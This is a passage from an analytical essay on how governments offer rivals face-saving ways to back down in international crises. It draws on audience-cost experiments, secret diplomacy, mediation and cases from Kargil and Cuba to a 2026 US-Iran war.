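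Michael Tomz ran the best-known early experiment on backing down, and found that leaders who did so lost substantial approval, even after accounting for what respondents thought of the policy. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, incompetence or damaged credibility. Other researchers have repeatedly found this loss of approval, including in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication that surveyed people in the summer of 2021.

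Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger noticed that the leader who backs down in this design has both made a threat and broken it, while the leader who stays out has done neither. Some respondents may disapprove of the threat itself, and better excuses for retreat won't change their minds.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested how Americans react when a president says that new information made backing down wise. Snyder and Borghard report that audience costs in this study "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape the public's view of the crisis in this way. Aldova's president might point to a survey showing that the island's harbour is silting up. This would shift the argument from her nerve to the harbour, even if nobody entirely believed her.

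Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, argues that a leader who threatens force but doesn't use it can reduce the punishment at home by taking a milder step, such as imposing sanctions, instead of doing nothing. Earlier experiments had mostly compared carrying out a threat with taking no action, although governments often do something in between.

The most useful test for a crisis between great powers comes from China. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, surveyed Chinese citizens in 2015 about an imagined conflict with Japan. Some respondents read only that their leader had made a concession, and their approval served as the baseline. Others read that the leader had also done one of five things:

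- promised to use economic sanctions instead of force
- described China as a peaceful nation
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations
- backed down in the face of American military threats

The first four justifications raised approval above the baseline. The fifth, backing down to the United States, pushed it below, especially among nationalists and hawks, because it doesn't let a leader say he chose to stop, as the others do. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain China's leaders, American military pressure may make it harder for them to back down. In the model's terms, the threat meant to lower China's chance of winning has also lowered the value of retreat.

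The first four groups approved of a concession more than people who got no explanation for it, but they may still have approved of it less than they would have approved of standing firm. If an unexplained concession is very unpopular, a leader could win some approval with a good speech and still be better off refusing to concede.

Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, have since designed a Chinese experiment around two justifications for dropping a threat: that the government is putting broader interests first, and that it is avoiding a strategic trap. The second is interesting for an off-ramp because it makes restraint look like a defeat for whoever set the trap.

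Explanations don't always work. In an experiment in Taiwan about a seized island, no justification prevented a backlash. Leaders may find it harder to justify losing territory they already hold than abandoning a claim or a threat. *Reneging on Alliances* (Quek, Souva and Xu, 2023) reports an experiment in which the excuses that help a leader drop a threat didn't help one who abandoned an ally. Respondents were more forgiving, though, when keeping the promise would have required a large sacrifice. Perhaps people see threats as tactics but alliances as obligations. A government that has publicly promised to defend a client may therefore find it harder to take an off-ramp than one that has only threatened an enemy.

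Most of these experiments use invented crises, but Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, asked Japanese respondents about their country's real, ongoing dispute with China. Some strategies for backing down reduced both the damage to the leader's support at home and the harm that Japanese respondents thought the retreat had done to Japan's reputation. These strategies generally didn't improve Japan's reputation among people abroad.

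A leader can persuade her public that other countries still respect theirs, whether or not they do. This may be enough if she mainly fears losing an election. It doesn't help a government that fears its rivals will respond to the retreat by demanding more, and it could even mislead a cabinet that believes its own explanation.

### Help from the other side

In Fearon's model, a leader ties her own hands and the opponent has to accept the result. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) tests three ways the opponent might loosen them: making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, and using normative framing, which means discussing the dispute in terms of accepted standards of conduct. Brenn, for instance, might warn that an attack on its ships will mean full-scale war, promise to leave Aldova's other islands alone, or describe withdrawal as what responsible states do under the law of the sea.

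Quek found that these strategies can reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the damage that respondents think it does to their country's reputation. Brenn can therefore use them to reduce the 8-point penalty without waiting for Aldova's president to find a good justification.

The result for counterthreats is surprising given the Chinese survey, in which yielding to American threats made things worse for the leader. A counterthreat gives a leader a respectable reason to back down, because fighting has become more dangerous than it looked when she made her promise, but it can also make backing down look like obedience. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who makes the threat and how much the audience already dislikes them. An outsider can't safely assume it will be the first, and reassurance is less likely to make the leader look obedient.

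An opponent can also do harm by celebrating. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo 2024) reports an experiment run in China during the trade war with the United States. Some ways of presenting a step back as a win made the Chinese public more willing to accept it from their government. When the United States used the same language about its own conduct, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. Brenn's ministers therefore have to keep quiet about who won even when they have made most of the concessions, which is hard because they also answer to voters.

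The terms of a settlement affect its popularity in a way the simple model doesn't capture. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) gave a large national sample of Americans a scenario based on a real U.S.-Russian dispute over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They randomly varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how the territory was divided.

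In some versions, the president was most popular with an even split, and getting more than half the territory in a negotiation lowered his approval. Below half, respondents cared much more about the difference between 30 and 50 percent of the territory than between nothing and 30 percent. This gives a leader who wants to be popular a reason to gamble. In an invented example, 20 percent of voters approve if she gets nothing, 25 percent if she gets 30 percent of the territory, and 60 percent if she gets half. Accepting 30 percent of the territory gives her 25 percent approval. A gamble with an even chance of half or nothing gives her an average of 40 percent approval, although it wins an average of only 25 percent of the territory.

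A stingy offer may therefore earn an opponent no credit, while a somewhat larger offer that looks fair could be enough. But an even split looks fair mainly when neither side has a better claim, as in the scenario, where nobody had developed the Arctic territory. If Aldova's soldiers have just landed on an island full of Brennish farmers, Brenn will reasonably ask why giving up half of its own island is fair.

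Hostile language from abroad made compromise less attractive. When the Russian leader spoke aggressively, the president's approval after a successful war was 18 percentage points higher, and approval fell for settlements that gave the United States less than half the territory. Gottfried and Trager connect this to the well-established psychological finding that people accept an outcome more readily if they had a say in it. Threatening language makes a compromise look imposed by the other side.

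For the same reason, it probably helps if the leader who has to defend a compromise to the public also proposes it. Survey experiments on security and economic disputes suggest that leaders who initiate a compromise can avoid much of the damage to their approval and reputation, though the effect depends on the audience's ideology. Ury's complaint that pushing a proposal marks it as one's own applies to the public too. Brenn might do well to let Aldova's president announce the fishing commission as her idea.

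### What surveys can say about rulers

Surveys are good at showing whether one explanation goes over better than another with the same kind of audience, but much weaker at showing whether a leader would survive using it. Respondents read about a threat and, a line or two later, a retreat. Snyder and Borghard suspect that this makes the broken promise far more noticeable than it would be in ordinary news, which may be why experimenters easily find that backing down hurts leaders and historians don't. Surveys may also make excuses look more effective than they are, because in a real crisis the opposition would be on television the same evening to rebut them.

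Linking approval to leaders' behavior requires another assumption. Gottfried and Trager treat approval as a stand-in for what leaders want because popular presidents tend to win elections. This is plausible for a president seeking another term, but much less so for a ruler whose main worry is a coup, or for the leaders Goemans studied who expected prison or death after losing power. Such rulers may not care about a few points of approval.

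Still, the public in an autocracy does react to broken threats. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed. A government that wants to be able to back down can apparently talk tough as long as it doesn't say exactly what it will do.

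Experimenters can't reproduce a government's power to decide what people hear. Every respondent in these surveys learns about both the threat and the retreat, so researchers are roughly measuring the political damage from a retreat the public knows about. An autocrat who controls the news can play down the threat, report the retreat as a success or leave it out. Vladimir Putin, who controls Russian media, may therefore have more room to declare victory than a survey would suggest.

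But control of the news has limits. In Chan and Quek's *Managing Nationalism* (2024), Chinese government messages made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt about it. The messages worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could see that the government was trying to persuade them. Subtle messages may therefore work least well on the people a cautious leader most needs to calm, and a government that has spent years encouraging nationalism will have more such people.

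A ruler also cannot hide a retreat from the generals who have to carry it out. They know what he promised and what he got, and in many autocracies they could remove him. Surveys of ordinary citizens don't cover them. An explanation that satisfies the public might still protect him indirectly, because officers planning a coup would rather move against an unpopular ruler than a popular one. But an opponent who wants to help an autocrat back down has to consider what the autocrat can tell his own security council, and there is almost no experimental evidence about that.

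## Secret promises, mediators and limited retaliation as ways to deliver an exit

How much a retreat hurts a leader depends partly on who learns about it and what they think happened. A government that wants its opponent to back down can make an offer in secret, word it so that each side can describe it differently, or send it through a mediator. It can also give both sides a chance to stop shooting without agreeing on anything. These methods protect different people and fail in different ways.

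### Yielding to a private threat

In Fearon's theory, public threats are more believable than private ones, yet governments make many threats privately. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explained this by adding a second audience, the people in the threatened country who may punish their government for giving in.

His game has two players, a challenger that wants a concession and a target that can grant it. The challenger moves first and can do nothing, threaten privately or threaten publicly. The target then gives in or resists. If it resists, the challenger has to fight or back down. Neither player knows exactly how willing the other is to fight. After a public threat, the challenger incurs an audience cost if it backs down and the target incurs one if it gives in, but neither incurs one after a private threat.

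Suppose Brenn demands that Aldova leave the island and offers the fishing commission in return. For Aldova's president, keeping the island without a fight is worth 100, fighting is worth 10, and leaving quietly on these terms is worth 55. If she thinks Brenn will fight with probability c, refusing is worth 10c + 100(1 − c), or 100 − 90c. She should leave if

55 > 100 − 90c,

which is true when c is above 0.5. Now suppose Brenn makes the same demand on television, and yielding to it in public would cost her 18. Leaving is worth only 37, so c has to be above 0.7.

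A public threat is more believable than a private one, but it also has to be more believable to work. If going public raises the president's estimate of c from 0.55 to 0.65, the public threat fails even though a private one would have worked. Brenn then has to fight or back down in front of its own voters. Kurizaki shows that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

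Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that private threats can be credible because they are risky to make, even though a leader can apparently drop them later without penalty. The threatened government may decide that the other side is hostile and stop cooperating on unrelated matters, so a government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to threaten.

Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States and Canada disagreed about where Alaska's southern strip ended. In 1903 the United States and Britain, which still ran Canada's foreign policy, sent the dispute to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and England's chief justice, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would impose the American line himself if the tribunal deadlocked. Alverstone sided with the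 Americans on most points, and Britain could present the result as a legal decision.

Secrecy of this kind mostly protects the side that yields, though not from the generals who have to carry out the withdrawal.

### Why an enemy might believe a secret promise

A golden bridge usually requires promises as well as threats. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader who faces strong opposition at home can make a promise more believable by giving it in secret, even though secret promises look easier to break. If she breaks her word, the enemy can publish what she said and let her domestic opponents punish her. The secret might also come out by accident, and her willingness to run that risk is further evidence that she means it.

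One of Yarhi-Milo's two cases is President Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972. Nixon privately assured Chinese leaders that he would not support Taiwanese independence and intended to establish full diplomatic relations with Beijing in his second term. Many conservatives in his party supported Taiwan, so a leak would have hurt him. Her other case is the secret negotiation between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) that produced the first Oslo accord in 1993. Israeli law had prohibited contact with PLO officials until that January, the month the talks began.

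The threat of exposure has limits. Aldova would lose the promised concession if it published Brenn's offer too early, so its threat is believable mainly once Brenn has cheated. Exposure also punishes the leader who made the promise, so the threat may do little to deter her successor. Nixon, for example, resigned in 1974, and the United States didn't establish full relations with China until 1979. China had other reasons to trust him, since both governments wanted help against the Soviet Union.

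### Private and public words in the Berlin crisis

From 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly demanded that American, British and French forces leave West Berlin. Katagiri and Min (2018) used this crisis in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* to test whether public threats are more persuasive than private ones.

They collected more than 18,000 declassified American documents. State Department records covered what Soviet officials had told American diplomats privately, transcripts from a government monitoring service covered Soviet public statements, and White House papers showed how determined senior Americans thought the Soviets were. Min explains in a summary of the project that the two researchers trained software to turn the documents into weekly measures of all three. They used *The New York Times* to record costly Soviet actions.

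Actions changed White House opinion more than statements did. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, the reverse of what audience-cost theory would predict. Katagiri and Min think this is mainly because public statements were noisy. The monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet public items about Berlin in those years, aimed at many different audiences. Private messages were rarer and more consistent, and their recipients knew whom they were for. When Kennedy and Khrushchev began writing to each other in 1961, Kennedy insisted that the letters stay "wholly private" so that both could leave out the usual Cold War polemics.

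Even a dramatic action can confuse its audience. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to warn the Soviet Union against intervening. Several Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was Nixon's attempt to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min credit private communication with settling the standoff.

The study covers one crisis and measures only how Americans judged Soviet determination, so it is better evidence about threats than about offers of a way out. In a draft from April 2018, Katagiri and Min also concluded that neither public nor private statements mattered much once they accounted for actions. If offers work like threats, a government that privately promises an exit may need to back the promise with action, such as withdrawing some ships, but others could see the withdrawal, which would make the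 promise harder to keep secret.

### What secrecy costs

A leak can destroy an offer. In December 1935, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to end Italy's invasion of Ethiopia by giving Benito Mussolini much of the country. French newspapers published it within days. It outraged the British public, Hoare resigned, and the plan was dead. (It was closer to appeasement than to a golden bridge, which is partly why secrecy mattered so much.)

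The possibility of a leak affects a private message even if nobody leaks it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a theoretical paper on private and public diplomacy, models a back channel that may become public. A leader using such a channel partly ties her own hands, because she may have to answer for her words later. This makes her threats more believable, but it also removes some of the protection that secrecy gives Kurizaki's target.

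Allies can also be furious when they learn that a deal was made at their expense. In the Alaska case, the tribunal's decision let Britain save face with its own public, but the two Canadian members refused to sign it, and many Canadians felt that Britain had sacrificed their interests to please Washington.

Secret deals can also fail when they reach a legislature. In a talk at Tufts University, the negotiation scholar Mikhail Troitskiy argued that early secrecy can build trust and make more agreements possible, but that people at home may feel blindsided if it lasts too long. Secrecy can also hurt mediators. They can't say publicly which side is obstructing the talks, so they take the blame when the talks stall.

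Armenia and Turkey had this problem in 2009, when they signed protocols to open their border and establish diplomatic relations after largely secret talks with Swiss mediators. Azerbaijan, Turkey's ally and Armenia's enemy, objected strongly. Turkey then wanted progress on Azerbaijan's territorial dispute with Armenia before going ahead, and neither parliament ratified the protocols.

### Wording that each side can read its own way

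Ambiguous wording works differently, because everyone can see the agreement and each government tells its public a different story about it.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. China detained the plane's 24 crew members and demanded an apology. The Bush administration thought the Chinese pilot had caused the collision and refused to apologize for it.

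Eleven days after the collision, China released the crew in return for a letter from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. He wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Prueher didn't accept blame for the collision, and wrote that it was still unclear exactly what had happened.

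In English, people can say they are sorry about a death they did not cause, but Chinese state media translated the phrase with words closer to a deep apology. Chinese leaders could therefore tell their public that the Americans had apologized, while American officials told theirs that the United States had only expressed regret.

Journalists compared the two versions of the letter at once, so it didn't depend on fooling anyone. Each government only had to avoid disputing the other's version. This was easier because China wanted a statement and the United States wanted its crew back, so neither had to give up its main goal.

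Ambiguity was less useful in the remaining disputes, because their outcomes could not be read in two ways as the letter could. The United States resumed surveillance flights near China in May. China refused to let the damaged plane fly home, so it left in pieces aboard a Russian cargo aircraft in July. China asked for about $1 million in expenses and rejected a US offer of $34,567.

### Withdrawing at a mediator's request

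A mediator lets a government yield to someone other than its enemy. The mediator knows more about both sides' positions than either public does, and can carry offers that neither side wants to make directly. People also seem more willing to accept a concession that comes through a respectable third party, as the Chinese survey respondents were when it came through the United Nations.

In the spring of 1999, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants had occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. By July, Indian troops were retaking the mountains near Kargil with heavy casualties, and the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask President Bill Clinton for help.

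According to Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes at the 4 July meeting, Sharif wanted American intervention in the Kashmir dispute in exchange for a withdrawal. Clinton refused to reward Pakistan for crossing the line and had a statement ready that blamed it for the crisis. He offered instead to take a "personal interest" in getting India and Pakistan to resume their own talks.

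Sharif agreed to a joint statement promising "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control. He could tell Pakistanis that he had responded to an American president, who would now pay attention to Kashmir. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who had declined an invitation to Washington, could tell Indians that he had conceded nothing. The wording also spared Pakistan from admitting that the men on the mountains were its soldiers.

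*We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises* (Heather Williams and Nicholas Smith Adamopoulos, 2025) treats Kargil as a leading example of a third-party off-ramp. It also mentions later reports that Sharif hadn't understood how dangerous the crisis had become. If those reports are right, Clinton may have helped partly by telling him of the danger, and face-saving may have mattered less than it seems. Pakistan was also losing the battle, so the case isn't evidence that mediation would have moved a government that expected to win.

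Clinton couldn't protect Sharif from Pakistan's army. Many officers resented the withdrawal, and in October the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who had helped plan the Kargil operation, overthrew Sharif. Kargil wasn't the only cause, since Sharif had just tried to dismiss Musharraf. The exit had worked for Pakistan as a state, but Sharif was imprisoned and then exiled.

### Stopping without an agreement

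Two governments can also stop fighting without negotiating a settlement. One retaliates in a way that looks serious at home but does limited damage, and the other decides not to respond.

On 3 January 2020, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders. Iranian leaders publicly promised revenge. Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops. Shortly beforehand, it told Iraq's prime minister that an attack on American positions was coming or had begun, but did not say exactly where. The Americans had their own intelligence and had already moved many people and aircraft out of danger.

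No American died, but Iranian state television claimed that 80 had, while Trump announced that Iran appeared to be standing down. Williams and Adamopoulos call this kind of exit "narrative manipulation", and it let each leader claim to have had the last word. They also recount that Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, posted an altered picture of Trump with slap marks on his face, while Trump tweeted, "All is well!"

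The strike was very dangerous. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later estimated that 100 to 150 Americans might have died if they hadn't evacuated in time. More than 100 soldiers turned out to have traumatic brain injuries, which the public learned about only after the crisis had cooled. If a missile had hit an occupied shelter, Trump would have found it much harder to say that all was well.

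A few hours after the strike, an Iranian air defense crew, on alert for an American response, shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Williams and Adamopoulos think the tragedy probably contributed to de-escalation. But it also shows that when a crisis ends without an agreement, frightened soldiers may not know the fighting is over. The tacit bargain between the two governments also settled none of their disputes.

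### The Iran war of 2026

Six years later the United States and Iran were at war, and most of the same methods had failed to end it. The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran responded by asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

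By early June an exit looked close. Murat Yeşiltaş's column *Why did Washington and Tehran both choose the exit?* (2026) described the war as nearing its end although the United States had not achieved its main aim of regime change. AsiaOne's *Trump calls off latest threats to strike Iran* (2026) reported that on 11 June Trump threatened to seize Iran's oil industry and then, within hours, called off new strikes because of a breakthrough in the talks. The breakthrough gave him a good reason to drop the threat, but Iran answered that it had made no final decision, according to The Straits Times' *Iran says no final decision made on deal* (2026). Announcing the deal before Iran had agreed to it may have helped Trump at home while making Iran's signature look like obedience.

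The two governments did sign a memorandum later that month. It gave them 60 days, which they could extend, to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear program and the lifting of American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. The memorandum broke down almost immediately. Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reported that a projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait and that the two sides then exchanged strikes for several days before agreeing to stop, but that halt didn't last either.

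In July, Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER!" and the United States demanded that Iran publicly declare the strait open and safe, according to The Week's *Trump issues fresh warning as US demands Iran secure Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Kurizaki's argument suggests that requiring a public declaration made it harder for Iran to comply. Iran could have quietly stopped firing at ships and called it a coincidence, but declaring the strait open would have looked like submission. But shipping companies needed some assurance, and a secret one would not have helped them much. The two governments also disagreed about who had authority over the strait, which was hard to leave vague once ships were moving through it.

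Later that month, neither side reported an attack for three days. ABC11's *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) reported that mediators said they were making progress, while Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was negotiating with the United States. Such a denial protects a government from its hardliners but also makes it difficult to prepare them for a deal.

In September, Iran tried to offer Trump a face-saving way out. Through mediators in New York, it offered to end the fighting and reopen the strait within seven days if the United States lifted the blockade, released frozen Iranian money and waived sanctions on oil sales. Most of these conditions repeated terms of the failed June agreement. AP's *Where things stand after Iran's new pitch for a deal* (2026) reports that Iran also suggested a quick deal might help Trump in November's midterm elections.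 Trump responded to the offer by posting a map that labelled the strait the "Trump Strait".

After his party lost heavily in the midterms, Trump acknowledged that voters "didn't like the war" but said he would make the same decision again. The United States and Iran were quietly negotiating through Qatar, according to Mostafa Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). In public, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that American voters had made their choice and it was time for the White House to make its own. His statement probably made it harder for Trump to offer a concession, because he would have seemed to be taking orders from both his voters and Tehran. Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled again by 18 November.

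Some American commentators now argued that Washington needed an exit as much as Tehran did. In *A Way Out Of a Mess*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Michael Brendan Dougherty (2026) warned that an ultimatum banning all uranium enrichment would force the United States to escalate or back down whenever Iran tested it. He recommended using Oman or other third parties to arrange side deals that would save face for both countries. Even when the stronger side in a war is in no danger of defeat, its president may find it hard to admit that it failed to achieve its aims.

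There was no deal in early December. On 3 December, Trump praised "the best Blockade in Naval history", as CBS News reported, and argued that the United States didn't need an agreement. The next day, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Attacks on tankers continued, though the fighting was much less intense than in the war's first weeks. On 6 December, Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible but that "there is no trust", as ABC News reported. He said the Americans had betrayed every negotiation, either by starting a war or by breaking agreements.

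Saving face was only part of the problem. The two governments disagreed about Iran's nuclear program, its hidden stock of enriched uranium and control of the strait, and better wording would not have settled any of these disputes. Each may also have thought that waiting would improve its position, as Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst whom AP quoted in September, suggested.

### Preparing a way out before a crisis

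Negotiators in a crisis often have to improvise channels and find mediators during the fighting. Williams and Adamopoulos of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want nuclear-armed states to arrange both in advance. They think the most important function of an off-ramp may be to give leaders a pause in which to reconsider.

Their most immediate proposal is for China to join the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which the United States and Russia notify each other of missile tests and other military activities. Russia used this channel to warn the United States before it fired the new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. They also suggest that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty study how recent crises escalated and where governments could have paused. For India and Pakistan, they cite proposals by the late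 arms control expert Michael Krepon for nuclear hotlines, wider notification of missile tests and updated promises not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They add that European governments could mediate more often instead of leaving the job to the United States.

These measures would help most when a crisis comes from an accident or a misunderstanding. A hotline can correct a government's beliefs about its opponent's plans, but it doesn't make retreat more attractive to a leader who already understands the situation and expects to lose office. Williams and Adamopoulos acknowledge that Russia's escalation in Ukraine may have been deliberate, and that domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle to using off-ramps than relations between governments.

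When India and Pakistan stopped fighting in May 2025, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, declared victory, and an Indian naval officer boasted that India had met every Pakistani "misadventure" with strength. Such claims helped both governments stop. Williams and Adamopoulos warn that the claims can also stir up nationalism for the next crisis, when each public will remember the last one as a victory.

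## How the Jupiter missile trade was made and carried out

Kennedy and Khrushchev used most of these methods at once in October 1962. Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would also leave Turkey. Historians can now follow the deal almost hour by hour through letters, cables and tape recordings, although Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin left different accounts of what they had agreed.

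The missiles in Turkey were Jupiters, which carried nuclear warheads and could hit cities in the western Soviet Union. The United States had fifteen there and thirty in Italy, under arrangements NATO approved in the late 1950s. They stood above ground and took time to prepare for launch, so an enemy could easily destroy them before they were fired. By 1962, Kennedy thought they had little military use.

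On 16 October, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, almost immediately suggested negotiating a swap, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. On 22 October, Kennedy instead demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine.

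### Two letters from Moscow

U Thant, the Burmese acting secretary-general of the United Nations, was the first to offer both governments a way to pause. On 24 October he asked the Soviet Union to stop shipping arms to Cuba, and the United States to suspend the blockade, for two or three weeks of talks. Khrushchev agreed, but Kennedy did not, because Soviet crews could have finished the missile sites in the meantime. U Thant then asked only that Soviet ships stay away from the blockade line and that American ships avoid confronting them, and both leaders accepted. This made a clash at sea less likely but left the missiles in Cuba.

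On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*) in which he called U Thant's first plan "a way out of the situation". He insisted that the missiles were defensive, recalled the two wars he had been through, and compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder the two leaders pulled, he wrote, the tighter the knot would get, until even the man who tied it could not undo it.

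Khrushchev's proposal took up only a few lines. The Soviet Union would declare that its ships were carrying no weapons to Cuba, and the United States would declare that it would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who tried. Then, he wrote, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear". He didn't mention Turkey or explicitly offer to remove the missiles.

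A clearer version reached Washington the same day through John Scali, a reporter for ABC News. Alexander Fomin, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy, asked him whether the United States would promise not to invade if the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles and never replaced them. American officials took this as a message from Moscow, though Fomin seems to have acted without instructions.

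Khrushchev added a demand the next morning, before Kennedy had replied. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) offered to remove the weapons from Cuba if the United States removed "its analogous means from Turkey". He pointed out that Kennedy was upset about missiles 90 miles from the American coast, while Soviet and Turkish sentries could see each other across the border.

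Under Khrushchev's new proposal, each government would promise in the Security Council not to invade the other's ally, and inspectors would check both withdrawals if Cuba and Turkey let them in. Khrushchev wanted everything finished within a month. He sent a copy of the letter to U Thant, whom he now described as a mediator, and had it broadcast on the radio.

### Kennedy's argument with his advisers

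Kennedy secretly taped meetings of his advisers in the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains edited transcripts of that day's meetings. McGeorge Bundy, who transcribed the tapes himself, had been Kennedy's national security adviser and so had a stake in the story, but he included long stretches in which the president disagrees with him.

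Kennedy learned of the second letter from a news wire, and at first some people in the room thought the reporter had made a mistake. He soon decided that the offer put him in an "insupportable position". He told the group that to any rational person "it will look like a very fair trade". If he refused and then bombed Cuba, he would have to explain why he had started a war over the Jupiters, which he had already wanted to remove.

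Most of Kennedy's advisers worried about how a trade would affect NATO. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, thought a trade was "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. Bundy warned that every ally would see the United States as selling out Turkey to protect itself. He said this view was irrational and even crazy, "but it's a terribly powerful fact". Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, worried that Khrushchev would move on from Turkey to other American bases.

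Kennedy kept asking whether anyone had talked to the Turks, and nobody had. George Ball, the under secretary of state, explained that the Turks, if asked, would take the question to NATO, and Moscow would soon learn that Washington was considering a trade. Kennedy complained that the Turks were bound to reject a public Soviet proposal, and that a private one would have given him a chance to negotiate with them. Khrushchev had made his demand harder to grant by broadcasting it, as Kurizaki's argument about public threats would predict.

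Kennedy also thought that the allies were judging the trade on the assumption that the blockade would simply continue, without knowing that he might order an attack on Cuba within two or three days. If the Soviet Union then seized West Berlin or struck Turkey, he thought, they would decide that the trade had been a good offer. He remarked on "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow". Dillon expected the allies to oppose both the trade and the attack.

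In the afternoon the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a massive air strike by Monday, 29 October, followed by an invasion, unless there was clear evidence that the Soviet Union was dismantling the missiles. Then the group learned that a surface-to-air missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, described how the crisis might escalate. American planes would keep flying over Cuba, and some would be lost. The United States would then have to attack in force, the Soviet Union would probably hit the Jupiters in Turkey, and NATO would have to hit back. To reduce that danger, McNamara wanted to disable the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba and cover their targets with submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, if McNamara was willing to give up the Jupiters anyway, the United States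 shouldn't trade them and avoid the invasion. By then Ball had also come to support a trade, and said that if NATO couldn't survive one, "it isn't that good to us".

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought Kennedy could still get a settlement that left Turkey out. He argued that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say, "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion." Thompson also feared that trading missile for missile and technician for technician could leave Soviet forces in Cuba. Several advisers had been suggesting that Kennedy accept the terms of the first letter and put off the second, a tactic later nicknamed the Trollope ploy. The name comes from a scene in Anthony Trollope's fiction in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. According to the History News Network, participants and historians still disagree about who thought of the tactic.

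Kennedy agreed to try, but he expected Khrushchev to come back and insist on the missiles in Turkey. Bundy and Blight point out that nobody in the room was enthusiastic about attacking Cuba, so it would be misleading to call this an argument between a dove and a group of hawks. Kennedy worried more about defending a refusal to the world, while Bundy worried more about defending a trade to NATO.

The reply went out at 8:05 that evening, and the White House released it to the press. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, President Kennedy (1962) summarized Khrushchev's first letter as an offer to remove the weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision. Khrushchev had not offered that much. In return, Kennedy would end the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba" once the United Nations had arrangements to check compliance. He offered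 to discuss wider arms questions later with his allies and didn't mention Turkey.

### What nine officials agreed to say

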